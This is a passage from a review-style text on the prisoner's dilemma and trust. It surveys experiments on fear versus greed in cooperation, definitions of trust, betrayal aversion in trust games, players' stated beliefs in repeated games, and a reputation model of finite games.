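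In 2003, Simpson tried to isolate each motive completely to test whether men defect out of greed and women out of fear. A game contains no temptation if T equals R and no exploitation loss if P equals S. The results supported the prediction about greed but not the one about fear. In *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* (2005), Kuwabara objected that players in Simpson's fear game had little reason to expect exploitation, because when T equals R for both players, neither gains by exploiting a cooperator. Kuwabara designed an asymmetric game that restored the risk of exploitation. Its results supported the prediction about fear, and part of the difference between the sexes came from what participants expected of their partners.

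In 2018, Friederike Mengel compared 73 games from many experiments and reached the opposite conclusion to Ahn and colleagues. She measured the exploitation loss as a share of P, the temptation as a share of T and the gain from mutual cooperation as a share of R. The loss best explained differences in cooperation, and temptation explained nothing once she accounted for the other two. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed her data and found that the result depended on which games she included. Seven of the 73 were not strict prisoner's dilemmas, and leaving them out cut the estimated effect of the loss by almost half. In the 36 games that also satisfied 2R > T + S, the effect was close to zero. Where that condition fails, a higher S makes one-sided cooperation more attractive to anyone who cares about the pair's total earnings, so Mengel's result may have had little to do with fear. But 36 games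 are too few to rule out a moderate effect of either fear or temptation.

Gächter and colleagues then ran their own experiments, with 1,993 participants in all. In the two main ones, R was always 500 units. The exploitation loss was 55 or 90 percent of P, the temptation 17 or 38 percent of T, and the gain from mutual cooperation 20 or 60 percent of R, which makes eight games. They recruited 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to play all eight without learning any results in between. Another 1,609 online workers played one game each. Averaging the four games at each level gives these percentages of cooperation:

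| | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small loss / large loss** | 38 / 36 | 50 / 48 | 56 / 55 |
| **Small temptation / large temptation** | 41 / 33 | 54 / 44 | 56 / 55 |
| **Small gain / large gain** | 32 / 42 | 46 / 52 | 52 / 59 |

A larger gain from mutual cooperation increased cooperation in all three groups, as it had in a preliminary experiment with 62 students. Temptation reduced cooperation only among people who played all eight games. The size of the loss had no significant effect in any group. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2021), an earlier version without the single-game experiment, reported as its main finding that temptation reduces cooperation, but this conclusion changed with further evidence.

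Gächter and colleagues suggest that temptation stands out when people can compare games with high and low values of T. Participants in Ahn and colleagues' experiment also played several games, so the same contrast may have contributed to the effect of greed there. In a further experiment, fear outweighed greed when the costs of cooperation exceeded its gains, whether participants changed partners each game or kept the same one. This was mainly because of how the incentives compared across dilemmas, rather than their absolute size. If people judge payoffs by comparison, there may be no general ranking of fear and greed.

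The finding that the loss does not matter also needs some qualification, because the experiment tested fear more weakly than temptation. The indices are percentages, so the large loss exceeded the small one by only 70 or 140 units, while the large temptation exceeded the small one by 200. Because the experimenters varied the gain by changing P, the games with a larger gain also had a smaller loss in units (110 or 180, compared with 220 or 360). This probably explains only a little of the gain's effect, since changing the loss with P fixed made almost no difference.

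Neither fear nor temptation explains the effect of the gain, because the gain doesn't change what a player earns by exploiting a cooperator or what she loses to a defector. Gächter and colleagues list several motives that could explain it, including concern for joint earnings, a wish to do what is best for the pair as a team, and reciprocity towards a partner who seems likely to cooperate. They also suggest that the loss had no effect because it matters only to people who think their partner is likely to defect, and most of those people want to defect anyway. If so, doubt about a partner can cause defection in a single round even though the size of the loss makes no difference.

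### When the odds of cooperation are known

How many points a player gives up by cooperating depends on what the partner does. A player who believes the partner will cooperate with probability q gives up q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S) points on average by cooperating instead of defecting. This expected loss is 20 − 15q in Game A, so it falls from 20 points to 5 as q rises from 0 to 1. In Game B, it is 5 + 15q, so it rises from 5 points to 20. If people cooperated whenever the expected loss was small enough, reassurance about the partner would increase cooperation in Game A and reduce it in Game B.

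Ng and colleagues classify games by an index of riskiness, (R − S)/((R − S) + (T − P)), which compares how much the partner's move affects a cooperator with how much it affects a defector. A value above one half means that the exploitation loss exceeds the temptation. The index is 0.71 in Game A and 0.29 in Game B. An earlier study by Ng and Au found that in riskier games, expecting cooperation was more strongly linked to cooperating. But the study only asked people what they expected, and someone who has already decided to cooperate may assume that others will do the same.

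The 2024 study therefore included an experiment that controlled what participants expected their partners to do. The 210 participants, students in Hong Kong, each played two games with the same K of 0.39. One game had a temptation of 6 points and an exploitation loss of 134, and the other reversed these values. Before each decision, participants saw the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that a computer would cooperate on the partner's behalf. Each additional percentage point raised the odds of cooperating by about 5 percent in the game with the large loss and by about 2 percent in the game with the large temptation. Participants cooperated more in the game with the small loss when the announced probability was 30 percent or less, and more in the game with the small temptation when it was 70 percent or more.

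Both gaps therefore influence people, but at different levels of confidence. The points lost by cooperating cannot be the whole explanation, because greater confidence increased cooperation even in the game where it increased that loss. Some participants presumably wanted to match a cooperative partner. Concern for joint earnings may have weakened the effect of confidence in that game, since exploiting a cooperator earned the pair 450 points and mutual cooperation only 412. When the announced probability is zero, fear does not describe what keeps people from cooperating, because they know that they will get S if they cooperate and that being generous means giving up 134 points.

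In another of their experiments, 183 students played 48 games with the odds unspecified. They cooperated less in games with a higher greed index, while the fear index made no difference. Half the games paid out gains and half imposed losses. Cooperation was slightly lower with losses (32 percent compared with 35 percent), but only when the exploitation loss was at least as large as the temptation. Ng and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, which would make S especially unattractive when it means losing money. However, the difference was largest when the exploitation loss and the temptation were equal, whereas a simple account based on fear would predict the largest difference where the exploitation loss was greatest.

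### What carries over to repeated games

The weak effect of S in single rounds is weak evidence about repeated games. In repeated games, the threshold belief p* rises with the exploitation loss, so S matters even to players who care only about points. Cooperation did depend on S in the experiment by Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo. But they compared games with l at 1 and at 8, a much wider range than in the single-round experiments by Gächter and colleagues, which compared 0.37 with 0.60 and 2.2 with 3.6.

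Martínez-Martínez and Normann changed S and T by equal amounts, so the effects of the two changes can be compared directly. Their neutral game had T = 18, R = 14, P = 10 and S = 6, so g and l were both 1. In a defensive version they lowered S to 2, which raised l to 2, and in an offensive version they raised T to 22, which raised g to 2. Each of 72 participants played 21 repeated games, seven with each set of payoffs, in groups of two to nine. Across all group sizes, lowering S reduced cooperation by about 9 percentage points and raising T reduced it by about 12. The effects on the opening move were larger, at 11 and 18 points.

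The greater effect of T is surprising if the threshold p* determines behaviour. The threshold was highest in the defensive game at every group size, yet cooperation was lowest in the offensive game. Players could react to each other within a tenth of a second, so they lost very little by being exploited. With two players, the threshold was about 0.002 in the neutral and offensive games and 0.003 in the defensive game, though it was much higher in larger groups. Players may have expected to react more slowly than the software allowed. They may also have responded to the temptation itself, or expected others to.

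Andres, citing a 2022 version of the study, writes that changes in S affected cooperation only in late repeated games. The 2025 version does not limit the effect to late games and estimates it over all 21 games. In sessions where players could choose intermediate levels of cooperation, neither S nor T had a significant effect, but cooperation was so low that it had little room to fall.

### Why a payoff effect does not reveal a motive

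Raising T can reduce cooperation more than lowering S by the same amount even if players feel neither greed nor fear and simply maximise their expected points. Such a result therefore does not by itself show that people are greedy rather than afraid. In the running example at δ = 3/4, suppose a player thinks her partner follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Raising T by 10 points raises her expected payoff from always defecting by 10p points, because she gets the extra points only if her partner follows grim trigger. Lowering S by 10 points lowers her expected payoff from grim trigger by 10(1 − p) points, because she takes the extra loss only if her partner always defects. With the same motive, she gives the change in T nine times as much weight as the change in S if p is 0.9, but only a quarter as much if p is 0.2.

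Andres, Bruttel and Nithammer (2024), in *Payoffs, Beliefs, and Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, planned an experiment to test this prediction. Participants choose between grim trigger and always defect for three sets of payoffs and nine continuation probabilities. The experimenters tell each participant in advance how likely their partner is to have chosen each strategy, and vary this probability between participants. If the model is right, optimistic participants should respond mainly to a higher temptation and pessimistic ones mainly to a larger exploitation loss.

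Changing a payoff can also change what a player expects her partner to do. In a symmetric game, lowering S for one player lowers it for her partner too. She may decide that he is now less likely to cooperate and defect for that reason, even if the larger loss alone would not have deterred her. Raising T tempts her to defect and also gives her reason to fear that he will be tempted. Fear can therefore account for much of T's effect on cooperation. Simpson's fear game has the reverse problem, because removing the temptation for both players also removed most of the danger of being exploited.

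Gächter and colleagues asked participants how likely they thought the other player was to cooperate, and used the answers to estimate how much of each payoff effect works through expectations. Among people who played all eight games, a larger temptation lowered expected cooperation, which accounted for 21 percent of its total effect among students and 15 percent among online workers. For the gain from mutual cooperation, the shares were 37 percent among these students and 23 percent among these workers, and 15 percent among workers who played only one game. These estimates assume that expectations influence choices and that nothing else affects both. If some participants chose first and then expected their partner to do the same, the true shares are smaller.

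An experimenter could separate fear of exploitation from temptation by changing one player's payoffs without telling her partner, and telling her that he does not know. Lowering S, her payoff for cooperating when he defects, would give her more to lose from his defection but no new reason to expect it. Changing T, her payoff for defecting when he cooperates, would show how she responds to her own temptation without giving her a new reason to worry about his.

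## Trust as expectation, disposition and willingness to be exposed

In everyday language, a player who defects because she fears exploitation does not trust her partner. But the word "trust" has several meanings, and evidence that restores trust in one sense can leave it unchanged in another. In *Trust*, Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa trace how researchers have variously defined it as an expectation, a lasting trait, a willingness to accept vulnerability or an act. In a social dilemma, it also matters whether the player's expectation concerns her partner's move or his motives.

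### Four things called trust

A player may expect her partner to cooperate without thinking well of him. Suppose he could gain today by defecting, but his employer would find out next month and dismiss him. She expects him to cooperate, although she is sure he would exploit her if he could get away with it and that most strangers would do the same. She then defects, so she does not risk being exploited.

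She may instead believe in her partner's goodwill, meaning that he prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting her. Suppose someone has told him, falsely, that she cheats. She knows that he would match her cooperation if he expected it, but she knows about the rumour, so she expects him to defect in self-defence. If she is also wary of strangers in general and defects, she trusts him only in the sense that she believes in his goodwill.

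General trust is a disposition to think well of strangers. A person can believe that most people are honest and still know that her partner cheated the last three people he dealt with. She expects him to defect, thinks he enjoys exploiting others, and defects too.

Finally, a player can expose herself to loss without any of these beliefs. In the version of Dal Bó and Fréchette's game with R = 48 and δ = 3/4, a player who chooses grim trigger over always defect gains 67 points if her partner is a conditional cooperator and loses 13 if he always defects. Even if she thinks four out of five people, probably including her partner, intend to exploit her, she should still cooperate in the first round.

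Many definitions combine these meanings. *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) quotes one that describes trust as an intention to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about someone. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi uses the word only for expectations based on a person's goodwill, and calls it assurance when the expectation rests on that person's self-interest, as with the employee who might lose his job. In his terms, a selfish player who counts on a selfish partner to protect their future cooperation has assurance but no trust. The broader usage is more convenient for repeated games, because a player decides by comparing her estimate of how likely the partner is to cooperate, whatever his reasons, with the threshold belief p*.

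A cooperative move in a prisoner's dilemma does not show which kind of trust, if any, lies behind it. Yamagishi and colleagues separate placing trust from cooperating. A theatregoer who leaves her coat on her seat while she goes to the restroom places trust in her neighbours, because she may lose the coat. A neighbour who leaves it alone cooperates, because he passes up a gain that would have been smaller than her loss. A player who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma does both at once, giving up something to benefit the partner and becoming vulnerable to him.

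### Deutsch's experiments

Morton Deutsch used the prisoner's dilemma to study trust in 1958, in what he believed were the first experiments on the subject. He defined trust as expecting something to happen and acting on that expectation, despite standing to lose more if wrong than one gains if right. If gains and losses are counted in points, cooperation meets this demanding standard only when p* is above one half. In the running example (T = 50, R = 40, P = 25, S = 12), a player using grim trigger at δ = 1/2 risks 13 points to gain 5, which would count as trust. At δ = 3/4 the player risks 13 points to gain 35, which would not count.

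In Deutsch's game, each player won 9 if both cooperated and lost 9 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector won 10 and the cooperator lost 10. The temptation and the exploitation loss were therefore only 1 each, while mutual cooperation was worth 18 more than mutual defection. Deutsch told players either to care about the other person's welfare as well as their own (cooperative), to care only about their own (individualistic), or to do well for themselves and better than the other person (competitive). He counted a cooperative choice as trusting. In the main experiment, 89 percent of players with the cooperative instruction cooperated, compared with 12.5 percent of those with the competitive one, and the individualistic players fell in between.

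Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa criticise Deutsch for not checking whether players adopted the motives he assigned. His instructions also told the cooperative players that their partner cared about them too, which gave them both a reason to want mutual cooperation and a reason to expect it. The experiment therefore can't show how much each reason contributed to their cooperation.

A further experiment by Deutsch, published in 1960, came closer to separating doubt about the other player from other reasons for defecting. Participants made one choice under ordinary conditions and another after receiving a promise that the other player would cooperate. Those who had cooperated the first time usually cooperated again. Most of those who had defected the first time did so again, even though they now had reason to think the other player would cooperate. If they believed the promise, doubt cannot explain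 their second choice, and it may not have been the main reason for their first.

### Wanting cooperation and expecting it

Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel combined these ideas in a 1977 review of twenty years of experimental games. According to their goal/expectation theory, a player cooperates only if she has the goal of mutual cooperation and expects the other player to cooperate. A player with only the goal defects to protect herself, while one with only the expectation defects to take advantage, as Deutsch's suspicious participants seem to have done.

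The goal need not come from kindness. A selfish player can adopt it once she realises that she depends on the other player and that he will not go on cooperating unless she does. Some of the evidence for this came from experiments that changed only how players saw the payoffs. Take a game with T = 18, R = 12, P = 6 and S = 0. An experimenter can split each payoff into what a player's move gives her and what it gives the other player, and can do so in more than one way:

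| | Gives oneself | Gives the other player |
|---|---|---|
| **First display: cooperate** | 6 | 6 |
| **First display: defect** | 12 | −6 |
| **Second display: cooperate** | 0 | 12 |
| **Second display: defect** | 6 | 0 |

Both displays describe the same game, since the two players' moves add up to the same payoffs in each. For example, if both cooperate under the second display, each gives herself nothing and receives 12 from the other. Yet people cooperated unusually often when the display showed their best results coming from the other player, as the second one does. They were also quick to return cooperation and slow to retaliate. Pruitt suggested that such a display draws attention to a player's dependence on the other, which encourages the goal of mutual cooperation. It could also make her expect more cooperation, if she assumes that the other player sees the same thing.

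Goals and expectations are hard to separate because people who care about others' earnings tend to expect the same of their partners. Pletzer (2018), a meta-analysis, found that expectations partly explain why such people cooperate more. Even people who cared mainly about themselves were more likely to cooperate when they expected their partner to. A pure version of the theory would predict this only if these people had also adopted the goal.

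### Kydd's threshold

Goal/expectation theory does not specify how confident a player has to be to cooperate. The political scientist Andrew Kydd supplied a threshold in a model of relations between states, which he applied to the Cold War in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Trust in this model is belief in the other state's goodwill. A state is trustworthy if it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side, and untrustworthy if it prefers exploitation. Each state knows only its own type.

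Suppose two players face the payoffs of the running example in a single round. Exploiting a cooperator pays 50 points, but a trustworthy player dislikes it so much that it is worth only 30 to her. Let t be the probability she gives to the other player's being trustworthy, and suppose for now that trustworthy players cooperate and untrustworthy ones defect. Then her two moves are worth

cooperate: 40t + 12(1 − t)

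defect: 30t + 25(1 − t)

She gains 10 points by cooperating if the other player is trustworthy and loses 13 if he is not. She should therefore cooperate if 10t is greater than 13(1 − t), so t must exceed 13/23, or about 0.57. At t = 0.5 she defects, even though she prefers mutual cooperation to any other outcome. If the other player is in the same position, both defect even though both are trustworthy. A stronger dislike of exploiting others lowers the threshold. If taking advantage of a cooperator were worth only 20 points to her, the threshold would be about 0.39.

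A trustworthy player still defects when he doubts his partner, so his goodwill alone does not ensure cooperation. Suppose his partner puts the probability that he is trustworthy at 0.7, and the probability that a trustworthy player in his position would be confident enough in her to cooperate at only 0.75. She then expects him to cooperate with probability 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.53, which is too low for her, so she defects. Showing her that he trusts her could be enough to change her mind, even if she learns nothing new about his motives.

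Kydd's threshold has the same form as p*, a possible loss divided by the sum of that loss and the possible gain. But p* concerns the partner's strategy, while Kydd's t concerns the partner's preferences. In a single round, only a trustworthy player has a reason to cooperate. In a repeated game with a high enough continuation probability, an untrustworthy partner may cooperate out of self-interest. A player who concluded from Kydd's model that she should never cooperate with such a partner would give up gains that both could have had.

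### General trust

A player paired with a stranger must rely mostly on her view of people in general. Questionnaires measure this view by asking whether people agree with statements such as "Most people are basically honest", from a scale by Yamagishi.

Yamagishi extended goal/expectation theory to explain what people do when they want cooperation but don't expect it. They can pay for a system that punishes defectors, which gives others a selfish reason to cooperate. In an experiment in Japan in 1986, less trusting participants contributed less to a public good but more to such a system. Yamagishi repeated the experiment in the United States with 48 groups of four and replicated the main findings. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese participants and cooperated more when there was no way to punish, but the two samples did not differ as predicted in how much they paid towards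 punishment.

Americans showed greater trust than Japanese people, even though Japan is known for close and dependable relationships. Yamagishi argued that stable relationships provide assurance, so people in them have less need to learn how to deal with strangers. This pattern does not hold in every society with close ties. Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa cite a 2025 study by Kwantes and colleagues that found higher general trust in China and Taiwan than in the United States and Canada.

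It is also unclear what the questionnaires measure. Glaeser, Laibson, Scheinkman and Soutter compared people's answers with their choices in experiments where they could entrust money to someone else. Standard survey questions about trust predicted whether a person was trustworthy much better than whether she trusted others, so people who agree that others are honest may be describing themselves. Past acts of trust outside the laboratory better predicted whether a person trusted others in the experiments.

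### How closely trust and cooperation go together

Balliet and Van Lange collected 212 estimates of the link between trust and cooperation, from studies in 28 countries between 1960 and 2011. Of these, 147 concerned what people expected their partners to do in the experiment, and 65 concerned general trust. The average correlation with cooperation was 0.58 for expectations and 0.26 for general trust. Expectations therefore account for about a third of the variation in cooperation (the square of the correlation), and general trust for 7 percent.

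The difference between expectations and general trust is especially clear in three of Yamagishi's own studies, all one-round prisoner's dilemmas in Japan with the same K-index. Cooperation correlated with expectations at 0.71, 0.74 and 0.86, and with general trust at 0.52, 0.05 and −0.10. Believing that people are honest is apparently a weak predictor of what someone expects in a particular game, where even an honest person may see nothing wrong with defecting.

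Balliet and Van Lange mainly wanted to know whether trust matters more when interests conflict more. They measured conflict with the K-index, on which a lower value means more conflict. Expectations correlated with cooperation at 0.65 in the 31 studies with a K of 0.33, and at 0.45 in the 18 with a K of 0.50. Newer studies tended to use games with more conflict, but the correlation was still stronger under greater conflict after controlling for publication year and other features. This difference was not significant for general trust alone, but only 25 studies were available to test it.

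Their explanation is that a large conflict of interests strongly tempts people to be selfish, so people pay more attention to whether others have good intentions. In games with little conflict, people may cooperate for other reasons, such as making a good impression. But a low K can come from a large exploitation loss as well as a large temptation. Confidence in the partner mattered more to Ng and colleagues' participants when the loss was larger than the temptation, so fear of exploitation could explain part of the pattern.

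The correlation between expectations and cooperation was 0.58 in both single-round and repeated dilemmas. It is surprising that repeated dilemmas didn't show a higher correlation, because repetition gives even a selfish player a reason to match a cooperative partner. However, most studies of repeated dilemmas looked only at the first round, and many of the games were short. The correlation was 0.43 when groups faced each other and 0.60 when individuals did. It also varied by country, from 0.44 in Singapore and 0.48 in the United States to 0.75 in the United Kingdom, although some of these averages are based on only five or six studies.

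These figures do not establish that trust causes cooperation, since people's decisions may shape their expectations. Asking about expectations before rather than after the choice made no significant difference.

### Playing with a trusted classmate

A stranger in a laboratory gives little scope for trust in a particular person. In an experiment at the University of the Balearic Islands, Acedo-Carmona and Gomila (2014), in *Personal Trust Increases Cooperation beyond General Trust*, had 54 third-year students each name five classmates they trusted. Several days later, each student played two prisoner's dilemmas of three rounds. In one, the partner was someone from the student's trust circle, though the student did not know which person. In the other, it was an anonymous classmate from outside the circle. Half the students played with a trusted partner first. These are the percentages who cooperated:

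| | Trusted classmate | Other classmate |
|---|---|---|
| **All rounds** | 82 | 60 |
| **First round** | 91 | 78 |
| **Third round** | 76 | 50 |
| **Cooperated in every round** | 67 | 39 |

The students knew that the third round was the last, so a payoff maximiser would have defected in it, and by backward induction in the earlier rounds too. Acedo-Carmona and Gomila conclude that the students cooperated out of an affectionate commitment to the people they trusted, not because they calculated what they would get in return. The high rate of cooperation in the last round partly supports this conclusion, but it doesn't show that the students cooperated because they expected their partner to cooperate. They may have wanted a friend to do well, and they were not asked what they thought their partner would do.

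The difference in the first round, before anyone had seen a partner's move, was not statistically significant. In later rounds, students were also reacting to what their partners had done, so a modest difference at the start could have grown through retaliation. The prizes ranged from a snack ticket to a pack of CDs, and the students did not learn what the prizes were until the end. With larger sums at stake, friends might find it harder to trust each other, or might care more about not letting each other down.

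### The trust game and betrayal

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced a game in 1995 that separates trusting from being trustworthy. A sender receives some money and decides how much to pass to an anonymous receiver. The experimenter triples this amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender passes all of her $10, the receiver gets $30, and returning half would leave each with $15. A selfish receiver returns nothing, so a sender who expects a selfish receiver keeps her money.

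Only the sender has to worry about what the other person will do, since the receiver already knows how much she has sent. Balliet and Van Lange left trust games out of their meta-analysis partly for this reason. Sending money is still an imperfect measure of trust, because a generous person might send some without expecting anything back, and a cautious one might keep it despite thinking well of the receiver. (Some experimenters have added promises from the receiver.)

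Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser used a simplified version in 2004 to test whether trusting a person is the same as taking any other gamble. A sender could take a sure $10 or leave the decision to a receiver, who would give her either $15 or $8. If p is the chance of getting $15, trusting is worth 8 + 7p dollars on average, which equals the sure $10 at p = 2/7, or about 0.29. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked senders for the lowest probability at which they would take the risk, and compared each answer with the share of receivers who had chosen to give $15. A sender whose minimum was no higher than that share had to trust, and any other sender got the sure $10. She could not improve the odds by exaggerating her minimum, so she had a reason to answer truthfully.

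Other participants answered the same question about a lottery with the same payoffs and chance of winning. According to Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa, people required a probability about 15 percentage points higher to trust a person than to accept the lottery. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called this betrayal aversion. Losing money hurts more when another person chose to cause the loss. Bohnet and other colleagues reported the same tendency in 2008 in a comparison of six countries.

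If betrayal aversion carries over to repeated dilemmas, players need more confidence than p* before they cooperate. Suppose the feeling of betrayal is as bad as losing another 5 points. In the running example, the loss from cooperating with a defector then rises from 13 points to the equivalent of 18, which raises the threshold from 0.27 to 0.34 at δ = 3/4 and from 0.72 to 0.78 at δ = 1/2. This could be one reason fewer people cooperate than you would expect from the payoffs alone.

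Chen Li, Uyanga Turmunkh and Peter Wakker argued in 2020 that what looks like betrayal aversion may instead be a response to ambiguity. People may feel less able to judge the odds when they depend on a stranger's choice than when they depend on a random draw. Someone who dislikes not knowing the odds would then demand better terms before trusting a person, even if betrayal did not bother her. The distinction matters for reassurance because reliable information about how often people betray others would reduce the ambiguity but not the pain of betrayal.

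Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning (2012) found evidence in the opposite direction when they told participants the odds and had them choose directly, instead of asking for a minimum probability. When the odds were poor, participants were more willing to trust a person than to accept an equivalent gamble. Dunning and colleagues later suggested that people feel obliged to treat a stranger as honourable, since keeping the money would imply that the stranger is not. If so, people may expose themselves to loss even with little confidence that the other person will reward them. The two methods may give different results because stating a minimum probability is a private judgement about odds, whereas choosing directly is an act towards another person.

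In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that people sent more money in a trust game after inhaling the hormone oxytocin. Later work linked this to lower activity in brain regions involved in fear. Together, these findings seemed to support the idea that fear of betrayal makes people less trusting, but Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa point out that other researchers have had difficulty replicating the oxytocin effect.

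Dirk Engelmann and colleagues, in *Decomposing Trust*, compared a trust game with several variants that each removed one or more influences, including risk, concern for the other player's payoff and betrayal. Beliefs about the receiver were the main influence on whether people trusted. The other influences mattered only among people who were fairly optimistic. Pessimists would have kept their money anyway, so disliking betrayal could not change their decision.

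## What players expect of each other and how they act on it

If doubt about the partner makes people defect, defectors should expect less cooperation than cooperators do. In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly varied the payoffs or group size and inferred what players expected. They can also ask players directly and pay them for accurate answers.

### Paid predictions in every round

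In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) had students predict their partner's move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that the predictions were generally accurate. All 302 students, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played with payoffs T = 63, R = 51, P = 39 and S = 22, so g is 1 and l is about 1.42. In half the sessions, every repeated game lasted exactly eight rounds. In the other half, the game continued after each round with probability 7/8, for an average of eight rounds. Students changed partners at random after each repeated game.

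The students played four repeated games before hearing anything about predictions. From then on, each student stated the probability that the partner would cooperate, after choosing a move but before seeing the partner's. The answer affected the student's chance of winning a small prize, under a rule that made it best to answer honestly, whatever the student's attitude to risk.

By the later games, slightly more than 80 percent of students cooperated in the first round, whether the games had a random or fixed length. In the random-length games, students underestimated cooperation by 11 percentage points in the first round and about 6 in the second, but by the third round the error was close to zero. Their predictions often differed from what they had seen. In 58 percent of cases, a student's first-round prediction was more than 20 percentage points away from the share of her past partners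 who had cooperated.

When one student cooperated in the first round and the other defected, both came to expect more defection. Those who had cooperated lowered their estimate of how likely their partner was to cooperate in the next round by more than 40 points on average. Those who had defected became equally pessimistic, presumably because they expected retaliation.

Aoyagi and colleagues also compared first-round predictions with first-round moves. The table gives the percentage of students who cooperated:

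| Stated chance that the partner would cooperate | Random length | Eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 50 percent** | 39 | 55 |
| **Above 50 percent** | 94 | 87 |

In the games of random length, players who were pessimistic about their partners were much less likely to cooperate, as we would expect if doubt causes defection. In the games of fixed length, the predictions made by first-round defectors did not differ significantly, on average, from those made by cooperators.

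### Whether pessimism justified defection

In the game of random length, cooperating requires little confidence that the partner will cooperate. Over the expected eight rounds, grim trigger earns 408 points against a conditional cooperator, and always defect earns 336. Against a partner who always defects, the totals are 295 and 312. A cooperator therefore risks 17 points to gain 72, so cooperating earns more on average if the probability of facing a conditional cooperator is above the threshold p* = 17/89, or 0.19. The average student expected cooperation with a probability of roughly 70 percent, so underestimating it by 11 percentage points should have changed few decisions. A student who defected despite putting the probability at 40 percent, about twice the threshold, seems to have wanted more confidence than she needed.

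That conclusion would be premature, because p* concerns the partner's strategy, while the students predicted a single move. Suppose a student thinks that 40 percent of partners will cooperate in the first round. If all of them are conditional cooperators, she should cooperate. But if they would cooperate whatever she did, she could earn 504 points against one of them by always defecting, and only 408 by cooperating. If the other 60 percent always defect, grim trigger is better than always defecting only if at least 72 percent of the cooperators would retaliate.

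A player who predicts that her partner will defect can also be misled, because he may be playing suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with defection but cooperates once she does. If she overlooks his first defection and keeps cooperating, she earns an expected 379 points against him, compared with 312 if she always defects. She might therefore do well to cooperate in the first round even if she is sure that he will defect.

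Aoyagi and colleagues used the whole series of predictions to estimate what students believed about their partners' strategies. In a simplified example, a player considers only always defect, always cooperate and grim trigger. Before the first round, she gives her partner a 60 percent chance of cooperating, so she must give always defect a 40 percent chance. She then defects while he cooperates, and she gives him only a 10 percent chance of cooperating in the second round. Only an unconditional cooperator would still cooperate after her defection, so she must have split the original 60 percent into 6 percent for always cooperate and 54 percent for grim trigger. The actual estimates cover ten strategies, allow for errors, and assume that players update their beliefs correctly and that those who follow the same strategy share the same beliefs.

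In the games of random length, about 10 percent of students always defected. According to the estimates, they expected everyone else to do the same, which would make defection their best reply. That expectation was badly wrong, since most other students were conditional cooperators. Always defecting earned only 77 percent of what the best reply to the actual players would have earned. These defectors fit very well with the claim that doubt causes defection, but there were only about 14 of them, and the estimate of their beliefs is imprecise.

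Doubt about the partner can't explain why some students always defected in the eight-round games. These students made up about 12 percent of players, and the estimates suggest that most of them expected their partner to cooperate conditionally until the seventh round. Given that belief, cooperating for most of the game could have more than tripled their earnings above the mutual-defection payoff. They may not have worked out how much cooperation was worth, or they may have disliked cooperating for some other reason.

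In both kinds of game, most students chose a strategy at or near the best reply to their own beliefs. The main exception in the games of random length was the roughly one in ten who always cooperated. They seem to have expected most partners to cooperate unconditionally, in which case they could have expected to earn more by defecting, so they probably cooperated out of some concern for their partners.

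### Beliefs about whole strategies

Asking about strategies directly avoids having to reconstruct beliefs from single moves. Gill and Rosokha (2024), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, did this with 394 students at Purdue University. The study used three of Dal Bó and Fréchette's games, with δ = 3/4 and R at 32, 40 or 48 (thresholds of 0.81, 0.27 and 0.16). Each student chose one of ten strategies for each of 25 repeated games, and a computer carried it out. In the first and last games, the students also estimated how many others had chosen each strategy, and earned more for more accurate estimates.

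Many students had little idea what to expect at first. The largest group with similar beliefs, 56 people, thought all ten strategies were about equally likely. Average beliefs still matched actual choices fairly well, although they changed less than behaviour did with the value of cooperation (R). Students expected too much cooperation at R = 32 and slightly too little at R = 48.

In the first game at R = 48, 30 percent of students chose one of the three strategies that open with defection. Gill and Rosokha count a strategy as a good response to a student's beliefs if its expected payoff is within about 3 percent of the best available. By that standard, always defect was a good response for only 7 percent of students, and the other two strategies for 9 percent each, so at most 25 percent of students held beliefs that made any of the three a good response. Some students therefore opened with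 defection although their stated beliefs favoured cooperation. There may have been many of them, because the three groups probably overlap a lot. Beginners may want more confidence than p* requires, or may not see how their beliefs bear on the choice.

Experience made beliefs more accurate. The excessive optimism at R = 32 declined, and the slight pessimism at R = 48 disappeared on average. Among students who had started with the same beliefs and a similarly cooperative strategy, those whose past partners' strategies cooperated 10 points more often expected nearly 8 points more cooperation by the last game. Students who expected more cooperation in that game also chose more cooperative strategies.

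Before the experiment, the students had answered ten questions about how much they trusted people in general. More trusting students cooperated more on average, but in the first game trust predicted neither their choices nor their expectations. The difference developed through experience, as trusting students responded more strongly to partners who cooperated and distrustful students to partners who did not. By the last game, trusting students were also more optimistic about others. General trust may therefore affect what people conclude from a stranger's behaviour more than what they expect of him at first. This could help explain why trust questionnaires predict cooperation only weakly in single-round games.

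### How a small doubt can sustain cooperation

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed how a little doubt about a partner can stop backward induction in a game of known length. In the paper's model, one player thinks her partner is almost surely selfish, but allows a small chance that he can play only tit-for-tat.

Take the running example with R = 40, and let the game last 100 rounds. Suppose for the moment that a selfish partner would defect from the start. If she cooperates until he defects and then defects herself, she loses 13 points to a selfish partner. With a tit-for-tat partner, she earns 15 points more per round than she would from mutual defection, or 1,500 in total. If she always defects instead, she gains 25 points from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing after that. With a 5 percent chance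 that he plays tit-for-tat, her expected gains over mutual defection are

cooperate until he defects: 0.05 × 1,500 − 0.95 × 13 = 63 points

always defect: 0.05 × 25 = 1 point

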